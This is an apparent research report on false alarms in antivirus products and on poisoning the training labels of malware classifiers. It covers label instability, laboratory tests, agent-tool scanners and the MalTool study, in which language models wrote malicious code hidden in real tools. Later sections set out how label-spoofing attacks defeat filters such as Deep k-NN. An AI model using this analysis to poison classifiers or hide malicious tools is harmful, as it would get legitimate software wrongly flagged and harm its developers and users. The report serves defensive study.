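ATLAS states that the mutated files poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise this ransomware. It does not name a model, measure any change in one or cite a published investigation. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database of AI failures, repeats the description almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. The attacker's motive is unknown.

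The entry also doesn't record a false alarm on legitimate software, and there is little reason to expect one. The attacker started from real ransomware, so a classifier trained on the files would mostly learn more about ransomware. In the Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab cases, the attacker started from harmless programs, which put those programs at risk of being flagged. Broken files could still do some harm, for example by teaching a model to rely on traces of the mutation software that a harmless program might share, but nobody has shown that this happened.

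A later campaign manipulated VirusTotal in the opposite direction, to make malware look safe. SC Media's *Malware campaign uses VirusTotal manipulation, legitimate news sites to gain reputation* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found suspected fake accounts that voted for malicious files and left comments calling them safe. The attackers manipulated these votes and comments, not the engines' verdicts. Few engines detected the files, and the researchers warned that security systems that rely on reputation might treat them as harmless. There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which corrupted data led to a false alarm on legitimate software.

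| Case | What the attacker or tester corrupted | Evidence that a trained classifier was affected | Legitimate software flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying experiments, 2009–2010 | Verdicts that other companies reused | None | No, only test files |
| Kaspersky Lab, November 2012 | Database of known malware | None | Steam, QQ and Mail.ru programs |
| Microsoft, March 2013 | Automatically written signatures | None | Printer software and a file utility |
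| Microsoft, from April 2013 | Signatures based on short fingerprints | None | Apparently not, but nearly |
| Microsoft, December 2013 | Not stated | None | Yes, program not named |
| MITRE ATLAS, 2020 | Training data, according to the entry | Asserted, not measured | None recorded |

Poisoning can be harder to trace in a classifier than in a signature, so the lack of a confirmed classifier case is limited evidence of safety. When a signature is wrong, an analyst can look up the pattern, find the files it came from and see that somebody altered them. Batchelder needed about six hours to work out what had happened to the printer software. A classifier's verdict depends on weights shaped by thousands or millions of examples together, so there may be no single file to find. The company could correct the verdict on the mapping app without learning that its training data had been poisoned.

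Microsoft's signatures reached customers about a day after the crafted files arrived, so the connection was easy to notice. A classifier might train on such files months later, when nobody would think to connect them with a sudden false alarm. Security executives told Reuters that even the damage from the earlier attacks was hard to estimate, because antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons and companies often correct them after only a few customers are affected.

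## False alarms in ordinary use and whom they hurt

Nobody has measured how many false alarms come from corrupted training data. But researchers have tracked how antivirus verdicts on the same files change over time, and testing laboratories count the harmless programs that antivirus products flag. Their results show how often verdicts are wrong when no attacker is known to be involved.

### Verdicts that change from day to day

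In 2020, Zhu, Shi and colleagues published the most detailed study of changing verdicts, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows files, which had first reached the service on 31 August 2018, every day for 396 days. The 65 engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times, or 178 times per file on average. More than two thirds of the changes came from an engine switching its verdict on a file and switching back the next day.

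About half of the files had no detections on the first day, and only 19% of those stayed that way throughout. The others were probably a mix of malware that engines recognised late and harmless files with temporary false alarms. Zhu and colleagues could not say how many were of each kind, because nobody had independently checked these files. Under the labelling rule of Joyce and colleagues, one engine's temporary false alarm on the day of the later scan is enough to drop a harmless program from the training data.

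About two thirds of the changes in verdict came after an engine update. In another 15%, the verdict changed from one day to the next although the engine's version number and update date had not, and the researchers had no good explanation. Even after 50 days, only 9% of the files had reached the point where no engine would change its verdict again.

Labels that combined the verdicts of many engines were steadier. With a cut-off of one engine, 42% of the files counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others. That share fell to 3% with a cut-off of two and stayed below 10% for every cut-off from two to 31, a range that includes the cut-offs of four, five and ten described earlier. But of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 used a cut-off of one engine, and 104 relied on a single scan.

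A stable label can still be wrong. To test accuracy, the researchers made 236 harmless programs. The engines flagged almost none of the 156 ordinary ones. The other 80 were obfuscated versions of two simple programs, one of them a text editor. Malware authors scramble their code to hinder analysis, but legitimate companies also do it to prevent copying. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of these 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. No cut-off for the number of engines that had to agree solved the problem. At least 45 engines had to agree before nearly all the malicious labels were correct, and at that threshold about half of the obfuscated malware went undetected.

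The sample was narrow, at eighty files made from two programs, and the researchers used the same obfuscation tools on real malware. Still, a developer who obfuscates the mapping app's code to protect it from rivals could find it wrongly flagged as malicious.

### Engines that follow one another

Zhu and colleagues also found that many engines do not reach their verdicts independently. Six of them, including Bitdefender, ESET and G Data, had almost identical verdict histories on about 98% of the files. To look for influence, the researchers counted how often one engine changed its verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. Several engines, including F-Secure and Comodo, often followed others, but no engine led all the rest.

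Timing alone does not prove copying, since two companies may react separately to the same new evidence. An engine was somewhat more likely to start flagging a file after other engines had flagged it steadily for a week. Engines were also more likely to withdraw a detection when others steadily judged the file harmless, but this effect was weaker. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a false alarm spreads a little more easily than a correction.

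*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), which tracks agreement between antivirus engines over ten years, cites Zhu and colleagues' result as evidence that label copying is widespread in the industry. It also describes a study of 734,000 programs in which some groups of engines agreed closely but the engines as a whole reached no consensus.

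Labels for Android apps also change over time. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that cut-offs of three to six engines best matched manual labels, but that their accuracy fluctuated between July and November 2019. This was partly because VirusTotal had dropped some scanners from its reports, including ones that had correctly flagged two malicious apps. The newer of the two test sets contained only ten malicious apps, so losing those scanners noticeably affected accuracy.

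In a much larger re-measurement, *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, updated the VirusTotal records of more than a million apps and found that some once labeled malicious are now labeled harmless. Each could be a corrected false alarm, but a label can also change because an engine has left VirusTotal. The names that engines give to malware families also change. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reports that changing VirusTotal results made a company's family labels inconsistent over time.

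### What laboratories find when they scan clean files

Testing laboratories measure false alarms more directly, by running products on files they know to be clean. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) gives results for 20 Windows products in March 2026. Kaspersky's product raised two false alarms, Microsoft's raised three and Panda's raised 54. The median was between nine and ten. Nine products raised more than ten, the most AV-Comparatives allows without lowering a product's score.

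Some of these errors seem to come from trained classifiers. Two of Microsoft's three detections had names ending in "ml", which apparently stands for machine learning. Six of Sophos's 19 were named "Generic ML", and six of Malwarebytes' 23 had names referring to AI or machine learning. The names do not show why a classifier made a mistake, and the results contain no evidence of poisoning.

The list also shows how widely products can share a mistake. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged something in the same harmless package, Thinkgrinder. Several of them use the same engine, so there were fewer than 15 independent errors, and different products may have objected to different files in the package. But if the same companies' engines on VirusTotal behaved alike, a dataset builder with a ten-engine cut-off would label the program malicious without any attacker's involvement. The VirusTotal engines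 might well do worse, because when Zhu and colleagues compared 36 of them with their desktop versions, most of the VirusTotal versions caught more malware but were wrong more often when they flagged a file.

No complete collection of legitimate software exists, so the choice of clean files affects the result of a false alarm test. AV-Comparatives collects its set independently and leaves out tools for breaking software licences and old files no longer found on anyone's computer. It counts several alarms on one application as one. Its results list the false alarms but not the number of clean files, so readers can compare products but cannot calculate a false positive rate.

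The test also covers only one point in time, so it can miss an engine that flags a popular program for a few hours and then stops. AV-Comparatives expects few false alarms on files with hundreds of thousands of users, because companies usually put such files on a list of known good software or fix the error quickly. False alarms on rare programs can also go unnoticed, because testers may not have collected those programs. The mapping app could trigger alarms on every phone it reaches without affecting any published result, especially as this test covers only Windows.

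Other tests have a different bias. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes a check that includes several hundred popular websites as well as legitimate software. Testing popular websites helps find errors that affect many people, but these are the sites security companies are least likely to flag by mistake.

According to AV-Comparatives, manufacturers sometimes dispute the results by arguing that a flagged file was too new, had too few users or had drawn no complaints. Some have argued that a file must be malware because other companies flag it on a multi-scanner service. AV-Comparatives rejects these arguments and calls the last one "copycat behaviour", which it sees increasingly often. This is more direct evidence of copying than matching dates, because the companies themselves cite another engine's verdict as their reason.

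Tests give manufacturers a reason to avoid false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) lowered the awards of products with high false alarm rates. But the incentive is strongest for the kinds of file that testers collect.

### Scanners for AI agents' tools

False alarm rates are much higher in a newer kind of scanner, which checks tools for AI agents. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks, often by calling tools, which are small programs that search a database, send a message or read a file. Anyone can publish these tools, so several companies have built scanners to check them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, February 2026) tested some of these scanners alongside conventional ones.

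The test set consisted of 4,846 tools from public sites, all treated as harmless. The scanners judge a whole code repository at a time, so the false positive rate is the share of the 1,147 repositories that a scanner flagged. In most categories of tool, the scanners from Tencent and AntGroup flagged from 30% to over 50% of repositories. VirusTotal flagged none, even though a detection by just one of its engines would have counted.

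VirusTotal's perfect score is less impressive given how few malicious tools it detected. The researchers had language models write malicious functions, then hid them in 5,727 other real tools. Because of a limit on requests, they submitted only 1,300 of these tools to VirusTotal, which flagged four. The rates below are averages of the published results over all categories.

| Scanner | Harmless repositories flagged | Tools with hidden malicious code flagged |
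|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 0.6% | 37% |
| Semgrep | 17% | 43% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36% | 37% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 38% | 37% |
| Bandit | 63% | 86% |

The scanners from Tencent and AntGroup flagged harmless repositories about as often as tools with hidden malicious code, so in this test a warning from either was almost no evidence that a tool was malicious. The comparison is rough because false alarms were counted by repository and detections by tool. Cisco's scanner caught the same share of malicious tools with very few false alarms, so that level of detection does not require high false alarm rates. Bandit and Semgrep look for insecure or suspicious code in general, so their flags are weaker evidence of malice.

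To check whether the flagged tools were really malicious, two of the researchers separately read the code and descriptions of 200 tools, chosen at random from those that at least one scanner had flagged. They discussed the suspicious ones and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of the 200. If their reading was reliable, the true share of malicious tools among those flagged is probably below about 1.5%. Reading code can miss well-hidden behaviour, and Hu and colleagues accept that a few of the tools may be malicious, but a few could not explain flag rates above 30%. They also cite another study that found malicious tools to be rare.

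Hu and colleagues do not explain what set off each false alarm. One likely reason is that useful tools do many of the things malicious ones do, such as reading local files and sending data to a server. There is no sign of corrupted training data. But anyone who used the Tencent or AntGroup verdicts to label training examples for a new classifier would mark more than a third of the harmless repositories as malicious.

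### Malloc and its users

False alarm rates do not measure how false alarms affect people. The fullest account from a developer comes from Terzi, co-founder of Malloc, the anti-spyware app that five antivirus companies flagged in November 2022. A list of spyware indicators from Amnesty International's analysis of infected phones triggered the alarm, and no corrupted data was involved.

Terzi learned of the problem from emails and Google Play reviews in which users accused the app of being spyware, a trojan or stalkerware (software for secretly monitoring someone else's phone). Some users left bad reviews, and many uninstalled the app, most of them new users. According to the antivirus warnings, Malloc could also record people through the camera and microphone, although it did not request permission to use either.

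Malloc needed almost two weeks to clear its name. It had to find out which antivirus companies were flagging the app and send each of them evidence, and it asked its users to contact them too. Terzi doesn't say how many people uninstalled the app or estimate the lost income, and as a co-founder she is not neutral. Still, her account shows how a technical mistake led to accusations in public reviews, where future customers could read them.

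Malloc then encoded the spyware names in its app so that scanners would no longer react to them, and this worked. But malware authors also hide text from scanners, and the experiment with obfuscated programs shows that engines may flag harmless software for doing so.

Two years later, Protectstar, another maker of privacy apps, made a similar complaint in *Shocking False Positives* (2024). It reported that leading antivirus products had classified some of its popular Android apps as malware, and it blamed the antivirus companies for a lack of care. Protectstar is also an interested party, and nobody has shown that corrupted data caused the alarms.

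### Faulty updates to Microsoft Defender

On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released an update to Defender, the antivirus product built into Windows. Defender then began to flag legitimate root certificates from the company DigiCert as a trojan, according to *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026). A root certificate is a small record that Windows uses to confirm the identity of websites and the origin of signed programs, and many programs rely on it. This was the same kind of mistake as a false positive on a program, although Defender flagged certificates instead.

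On some computers, Microsoft Defender removed DigiCert root certificates. According to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, this put secure connections and checks on signed software at risk. A computer without the right certificate can distrust legitimate websites and programs, so one false alarm can lead to others.

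An answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), the company's support site, quotes an explanation of the false alarms by the technology site Notebookcheck. After somebody compromised DigiCert certificates used to sign software, Microsoft quickly added detections for malware that carried those signatures. The false alarms came from the detection logic, not from corrupted data. The logic was too broad and also flagged the legitimate root certificates. Microsoft admitted the false alarms and corrected the logic.

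By 4 May, Microsoft had released a fix that restored the certificates on computers that updated automatically. Administrators who manage updates manually had to check each system by hand, and Notebookcheck reports that some users still saw the alert on a later version. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026), some users who believed their computers were infected had reinstalled their operating systems before the fix arrived.

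Defender had made a more visible mistake some years earlier, also because of a faulty update. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender causes 'mass confusion' after legitimate apps trigger ransomware alerts* describes how Defender identified Chrome, Slack, Discord, Spotify and Microsoft's own Edge browser as Hive ransomware. Users reported problems with programs built on Electron and Chromium, two common software frameworks.

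### Who bears the cost

The most immediate harm to users is losing access to a program. AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* points out that a blocked program may not run, and that people waste time cleaning uninfected computers, as did the users who reinstalled Windows because of the DigiCert alarm. Someone who depends on the mapping app for work could lose it during a journey, along with any saved routes stored only on the phone.

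The developer loses trust and probably sales. Terzi describes bad reviews and uninstalls, but neither of the two app makers published sales figures, so lost sales are a reasonable inference in these cases, and their size is unknown. The loss may also outlast the false alarm, because antivirus companies cannot remove one-star reviews when they correct their verdicts.

False alarms are likely to hurt small developers for longer. Microsoft corrected the DigiCert mistake within about four days, after administrators around the world complained, but Malloc had to persuade five companies one at a time, which took almost two weeks. Two cases are weak evidence, but AV-Comparatives' remark about files with many users supports the same conclusion. The developer of a niche app may have to prove that the problem exists, because there aren't thousands of customers complaining to alert the company at once.

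False alarms take up working time at antivirus companies and their business customers. According to AV-Comparatives, a single report of a false positive can cause a good deal of engineering and support work, and the false alarm itself sometimes leads to lost data or unavailable systems. Assuming an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier worked example, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours. At a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, it would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Even a modest rise in the false positive rate could therefore make a product too expensive to use.

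Lan and colleagues expect label spoofing to add to analysts' workload, because analysts would also have to examine altered files that contain no working malware. No company has published an estimate of this extra work.

Repeated false alarms could plausibly also teach people to ignore warnings, but the incidents described here do not measure this effect, and some DigiCert users did the opposite by taking the warning too seriously. Ignoring warnings is dangerous because a true one looks much the same as a false one. *Security Software False Positives* (2026), by text/plain, advises readers to take extreme care before dismissing a detection, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. A developer who tells customers to ignore a false alarm is giving the same advice a malware author would. Customers who follow it and find that the app works normally may be quicker to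 dismiss the next warning, which could be real.

### Could someone suppress lawful software this way?

A government or competitor might want these harms. Lan and colleagues suggest that malicious actors or state entities could pollute training data to censor legitimate software in the name of national security. They offer this as an extreme possibility and cite no case.

The Android and Windows experiments showed that corrupted training data can cause legitimate software to be flagged as malicious. The 2013 attack on Microsoft caused false alarms for real customers, although it worked through signatures rather than training data. Malloc's experience suggests that two weeks of warnings could seriously hurt a small company.

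The motive and the choice of target are conjecture. No public evidence shows that anyone has poisoned a classifier to suppress a particular program, whether for a state or a commercial rival. The leaked e-mails about AVG concern a competitor, but the intended victim was an antivirus company, and getting legitimate programs flagged would have been a way to embarrass it.

Poisoning training data would also have practical drawbacks for a censor. A government with power over an app store can order it to remove an app, which is quicker and more certain. Poisoning would make more sense for a government that had no such power or wanted to hide its involvement. That government would still have to wait for somebody to collect the altered files and train on them, and it could not be sure which products would then flag the app. Antivirus companies would probably correct a false alarm on a well-known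 app within days. An obscure app, such as a tool that a few thousand people use to get around censorship, would be a better target, partly because it would attract less attention from anyone able to investigate.

A competitor faces similar uncertainty but may need less, since a few days of warnings during a product launch could be enough to send customers elsewhere. Yet a motive is weak evidence of an attack. Some of the companies that flagged Malloc sell rival security products, and Terzi writes about having to argue with competitors over their mistake, but the cause was an ordinary error.

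### Why counting false alarms cannot reveal intent

A product's false alarms have at least two kinds of cause:

observed false alarms = ordinary errors + errors from deliberate corruption

Testers can count a product's total false alarms, but to calculate how many were caused by poisoning, they would need to know how many the product would have raised anyway. That number is unknown and unstable. Any estimate would have to account for the range in AV-Comparatives' test, where one product raised two false alarms and another raised 54 in the same month. An unusually high count could equally come from poisoning, a faulty update or a more aggressive setting.

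Comparing a product with its own past results does little to reveal an attack. Suppose it normally raises 1,000 false alarms a month. If these were independent, chance alone would often move the total up or down by about 30. The actual variation is larger because a single bad update can affect many programs at once. A targeted attack on the mapping app would add only one wrongly flagged program, which nobody could notice amid that variation. A large untargeted attack might stand out, but so would an ordinary mistake like the one with Chrome and Slack.

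When antivirus engines copy one another's detections, they inflate the count of false alarms. If one company's engine wrongly flags a program and ten others follow, a tester sees 11 false alarms with one original cause. The total would be the same whether that cause was an honest mistake or a corrupted file. The count may also miss false alarms, because engines withdraw some detections before anyone records them and developers with few users may never find out that a product flags their software.

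The type of program flagged is also a poor clue. Three products in the March 2026 test flagged a package named Quran, but they also flagged dozens of other packages, including games and programming tools, so ordinary error is enough to explain the result without religious censorship.

An investigator can tell a deliberate false alarm from an ordinary one only with evidence about the individual case, such as which training files influenced the verdict, when they arrived and who submitted them. Microsoft had some of this evidence in 2013. The mapping app's developer would have none, and a company that buys labelled files in bulk may never have received it.

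## Tests of methods for finding corrupted training data

Data sanitisation means removing suspect examples from a training set before training a classifier on it. Most methods assume that a corrupted example stands out, for instance because it has unusual features or similar programs carry a different label. Altered copies of the mapping app stand out very little, because they have the features of an ordinary app and all carry the same false label, so each copy makes the others' labels look correct.

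Researchers have tried seven existing methods against the Android and Windows attacks described earlier, and none reliably protected the targeted programs. Changing how companies collect and label files might work better, but nobody appears to have tested such changes against label spoofing.

### Comparing a label with those of its neighbours

Lan and colleagues tested a method called Deep k-NN against AndroVenom. For each training example, the defender finds the k other examples with the most similar features. If most of them have a different label, the defender removes the example. With k = 11, the defender would remove a program labelled "malicious" if at least six of its eleven nearest neighbours were labelled harmless.

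Lan and colleagues added 100 variants of TikTok, all labelled malicious, to the training data. They then applied the method and retrained each classifier. They tried every k from 1 to 15 and reported the results for k = 3 and k = 11, which gave the lowest attack success rates. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method hardly helped, and the attack still succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs against every classifier. The results at 0.1% were more mixed.

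| Features and model, at a 0.1% false positive rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, k = 3 | Attack success, k = 11 | Detection rate, no defence | Detection rate, k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 80% | 30% | 0% | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30% | 60% | 80% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 70% | 0% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
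| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 62.6% | 12.7% |

At k = 11, the attack failed completely against the boosted trees and both random forests, but the random forests also stopped detecting most malware. A classifier that flags only 9.2% of malware has such a strict threshold that it would rarely flag TikTok anyway. The defence itself caused the drop in detection. Even without poisoned data, it lowered the detection rate with MaMaDroid features from 58.9% to 12.1%.

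Lan and colleagues suggest that the filtering changes the mix of training data in a way that works poorly for tree-based models. One likely reason is that the method also removes correctly labelled programs that resemble the other class, such as malware disguised as an ordinary app. A classifier needs those difficult examples to work at a strict threshold. The method stopped a successful attack and left a usable classifier only with the boosted trees, and even then the share of malware missed rose from 13% to 31%.

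The method fails because the poisoned copies are one another's neighbours. Each of the 100 variants has 99 others with almost the same features, so its eleven nearest neighbours are probably all variants labelled "malicious", and its own label looks correct. To outvote 99 variants, the defender would have to set k to at least 199 and hope that the 100 additional neighbours were all labelled harmless. With a k that large, a malware family that resembled harmless apps could disappear from the training data, because the families in this dataset have only 100 to 114 members each.

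The method could help the attacker. If the training data included a correctly labelled copy of TikTok, most of its neighbours would be variants labelled malicious, and the method would remove the correct example. That might be why the attack succeeded more often against the neural network with the defence than without it, although with only ten runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

A smaller attack might be easier to stop, but Lan and colleagues tested the method only against 100 variants. With five variants and k = 11, each variant has the four others and seven genuine apps as neighbours. If the genuine apps are harmless, they outvote the variants and the method removes the poison. With seven variants, the method would fail, because six of each variant's 11 neighbours would be other variants. An attacker who knows about the method therefore needs very little extra effort to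 defeat it.

It is better suited to untargeted poisoning, where mislabelled apps are scattered among correctly labelled ones. Lan and colleagues tested this case by mislabelling 10% of the harmless training apps. At the strict threshold and k = 11, the neural network's detection rate rose by about 20 percentage points, but the boosted trees' rate fell by about as much.

### Outliers, training loss and voting

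Among the outlier filters described earlier, a sphere filter measures how far each example lies from the average of its class. A slab filter measures distance only along the line between the averages of the two classes. A related method, spectral signatures, picks out examples that are extreme in the direction in which their class varies most. All of these can miss a copy of the mapping app because it resembles real spyware.

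Loss-based filtering uses the errors a model makes during training. A common measure is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Suppose a partly trained classifier gives a copy of the mapping app a 2% chance of being malicious. If the copy's label is "malicious", its loss is about 3.9. An example whose label the model gives a 98% chance has a loss of about 0.02. The defender removes the examples with the highest losses. But as training continues, the model learns to fit the copies, p rises towards 1, and their losses fall to normal. A large group of near-identical copies speeds this up.

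Another method measures how each example changes accuracy. The defender trains one model on a small set of trusted examples and another on the same set plus the example being tested, then compares the two on other trusted examples. If the added example lowers accuracy by more than a chosen amount, the defender rejects it. This check caught every message of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes but missed the focused attack on a single email. The check could also miss copies of the mapping app, because one copy may not change any verdict, even if twenty together would, and the trusted examples may not include a similar app whose verdict would change.

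The check is also slow because it needs one round of training for each file in the training set. Yang and colleagues used about 169,000 files on Windows, so checking a set of that size would take about 117 days at one minute per round. Neither they nor Lan and colleagues tested the check.

Yang and colleagues tested six other defences against Bi-Iocane, using 100 poisoned copies for each of their 60 targets. Five were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of files from each class before retraining. Two of these, Beatrix and SCAn, come from research on backdoors. The sixth was Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method described earlier, with the training data split into five parts.

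| Defence | Basis of the method | Attack success, Defender labels | Attack success, labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.92% | 92.08% |
| Spectral signatures | Direction of greatest variation | 93.13% | 86.67% |
| Sphere and slab filters | Distance from class averages | 90.42% | 86.19% |
| Beatrix | Unusual correlations inside the model | 88.75% | 83.10% |
| Loss-based filtering | High training loss | 88.54% | 82.14% |
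| SCAn | Signs that one class mixes two groups | 92.50% | 84.29% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Vote among separately trained models | 88.88% | 86.38% |

The published averages differ by up to about two percentage points from those calculated from the eight classifiers' individual results, so the ranking of the defences is not reliable. Results also varied a lot between classifiers. Loss-based filtering lowered the attack's success rate against one image-based classifier from 100% to 55%, while voting raised it against one of the raw-byte classifiers from 86.67% to 95%.

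These averages combine 30 harmless programs with 30 malicious ones, so they do not show how well the defences prevent false alarms. If loss-based filtering did not raise the attack's success rate for either group above its level without a defence (87.50% for harmless programs and 96.66% for malicious ones), the rate for harmless programs could be anywhere from about 68% to 87.5%.

About 3,000 poisoned files carried a false "malicious" label, less than 4% of the files in that class, so a filter that ranked them all as most suspicious could have removed every one within its 5% allowance. A filter that picked files at random would have left about 95 of each target's 100 copies. The attack's success rates after filtering are close to the 83.33% that Yang and colleagues measured with 50 copies per target and no defence, so the filters may have caught a fair number of copies but left enough for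 most attacks to succeed.

Voting failed because splitting the training data into five parts did not change the proportion of poisoned files. Each part contained a fifth of the data and about 20 of a target's 100 copies, so all five models could learn the same wrong verdict. To guarantee a correct verdict despite 100 added files, the defender would need at least about 200 models, each trained on fewer than 900 files, which would probably reduce accuracy substantially.

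### Methods for accidental labelling errors

A separate line of research deals with wrong labels that nobody planted. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, present RoMaC, a system that sorts Android malware into families despite labelling errors. Because an example's loss fluctuates during training, RoMaC keeps a running average:

new average = γ × current loss + (1 − γ) × old average

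Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the latest loss. RoMaC removes the labels from the 10% of examples with the highest averages. It then continues training, using its own predictions as labels for those examples when it is at least 95% confident. Finally, six models that give different weights to rare families vote on each verdict.

Zhang and colleagues created labelling errors by obfuscating malware, which changes the family names that antivirus engines give it. With 70% of the samples obfuscated, RoMaC raised accuracy from 61.5% to 72.1% for one set of features. But it also raised accuracy from 78.3% to 87.8% with no obfuscation, so much of the gain may come from better training rather than from handling wrong labels. They estimate that 20% to 50% of the labels were wrong in their tests with obfuscation, so setting aside 10% of the examples would leave many wrong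 labels in place.

They also found that errors are harder to correct in rare families. A model has seen few examples of a rare family, so it often gives those examples the wrong label with high confidence. The mapping app could have the same problem. If the training data contain few apps like it, the correctly labelled ones may have high losses, and a loss-based filter could remove these examples, which help keep the app from being wrongly flagged.

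Where wrong labels fall can matter more than how many there are. *LAMDA* warns that errors concentrated in particular regions of the feature space can lower accuracy substantially even at low levels, and that they do more harm than errors spread evenly. Targeted label spoofing is an extreme case because all the false labels surround one program. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) flip between 10% and 80% of labels and measure how well a regularly updated detector finds unseen malware. This measurement does not reveal errors on a single harmless app.

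### Recording where files came from

Yang and colleagues recommend that dataset builders record each file's origin, limit the influence of near-identical files, and recheck labels that are disputed or change suddenly. They did not test any of these measures against Bi-Iocane and leave that to future work.

If companies recorded where each file came from, they could give files from public uploads less weight than files from their own vetted collections. The record would have to stay with each file when companies exchange it, because the crafted clean files of 2013 spread through such exchanges.

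Evidence of where a program came from can also support a "harmless" label. *MALET & Katalina* uses a program's digital signature, its developer's reputation and notarisation (Apple's malware check for software distributed outside its store). With this evidence, it labels 25,835 of 44,457 Mac files with no detections as harmless with high confidence. The other 42%, which could easily include a small developer's mapping app, lack strong evidence either way.

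A valid signature does not prove that a program is safe. In the same dataset, 93% of the malicious files were unsigned, but some of the rest carried certificates from a recognised authority. The authority later revoked the certificates of only 28.4% of those files, and some certificates stayed valid for more than 700 days after the malware became publicly known.

Signatures may be more useful for spotting altered copies. Changing an Android app invalidates the developer's signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate apps' original signatures. A company could then hold back any file that closely resembles a listed app but has a different signature. Lan and colleagues did not test this idea. Malware authors also hide malicious code in altered copies of popular apps, so the rule would hold back real malware too. Both kinds of file would at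 least go to an analyst instead of straight into the training data.

### Counting near-copies once

Limiting near-identical files goes to the heart of the attack, which depends on numbers. Take the earlier worked example, in which the mapping app has 12 harmless neighbours and its score is the share of neighbours labelled malicious. If an attacker adds 100 near-copies with the label "malicious", the score is

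100 / (100 + 12) = 0.89

and the classifier flags the app at a decision threshold of 0.5. Now suppose the company groups the near-copies and counts the group as one example, or equivalently gives each copy a weight of 1/100. The score becomes

1 / (1 + 12) = 0.08

and the app is safe. The harmless neighbours may include near-copies too, such as several versions of one navigation app. If the 12 form only four groups, the score is 1/5, or 0.2, which is still well below the threshold.

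An attacker could respond by making the copies less alike. If the company groups programs that differ on up to three features, but counts programs that differ on up to ten as neighbours, copies could fall into separate groups and still influence the app's score. Thirteen such copies would outvote the 12 harmless neighbours. The attacker could also alter 13 different mapping apps once each, producing 13 groups with no near-copies. Both approaches take more work than making 100 trivial variants, and less similar files have less influence.

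Grouping also creates a problem when a group contains both labels. Suppose the genuine mapping app is in the training data, correctly labelled, and is put in the same group as the 100 false copies. If the company gives the group its most common label, the genuine app is labelled "malicious" because the false copies outnumber it 100 to one. If the company discards mixed groups, the attacker has removed the genuine app from the training data. The safest choice is to have someone check the group.

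Companies would need to compare more than file fingerprints, because changing a single byte gives a file a new fingerprint. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined ten datasets that represent programs as images. In one Android dataset, no two files had the same fingerprint, but 16.9% of the images had an exact copy. Two apps can differ in their signing certificate or version number and still contain the same code, which produces the same image.

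Whether two programs count as near-copies also depends on the features compared. In one Windows collection, Larson and Leach found that 19.7% of the programs were near-duplicates when they compared images, but only 2.2% when they compared lists of measured properties. A company would do best to group files by the same features its classifier uses, since those determine which copies can influence a verdict.

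Removing near-copies appears to take little computing time. In *APT-ClaritySet*, Yin, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the code structure of 22,035 programs used by organised hacking groups and removed 47.55% of them as near-duplicates. The comparison took about ten and a half minutes on one server, not counting feature extraction. But they set a very strict similarity threshold to keep variants that behave differently, so an attacker's copies might differ enough to escape removal.

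Test scores often fall when researchers remove duplicates, which could discourage a company from removing them. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports that about 40% of the apps in two Android datasets were duplicates, and that removing them lowered one classifier's score by as much as 18.5% in relative terms. The score can fall even if the classifier is no worse, because a classifier can label a test program correctly just by having memorized it from the training data. Larson and Leach checked this by adding more copies of existing images to a training set, and accuracy did not improve.

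These studies removed duplicates to make benchmarks more accurate, and none tested whether doing so stops an attack. Joyce and colleagues' weekly limit on near-copies, described earlier, is the closest measure in current practice and was also meant for ordinary duplicates.

### Rechecking doubtful labels

Yang and colleagues propose extra checks for files on which engines disagree, files close to the labelling cut-off, and files whose labels change abruptly. Altered programs may meet none of these conditions. In the Android and Windows experiments, the average number of detections was well above a cut-off of four or five. A file's label also never changes if engines flag it from the first day onward.

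Lan and colleagues suggest searching for conflicting labels on near-identical files, which would be a better warning sign, but such conflicts are common even without an attack. Larson and Leach found 17,317 programs in one Windows dataset that belonged to groups with identical images but both benign and malicious labels. In *MALET & Katalina*, antivirus engines gave inconsistent results for 143 of 185 malicious files with the same structure.

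*DRMD* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, cites a 2016 estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, checking all 17,317 programs would take more than 200 days. The study also cites an estimate that developers may submit as many as 10,000 apps a day to Google Play alone. AI systems that analyse programs, such as Microsoft's Project Ire, could considerably increase the number a company can review.

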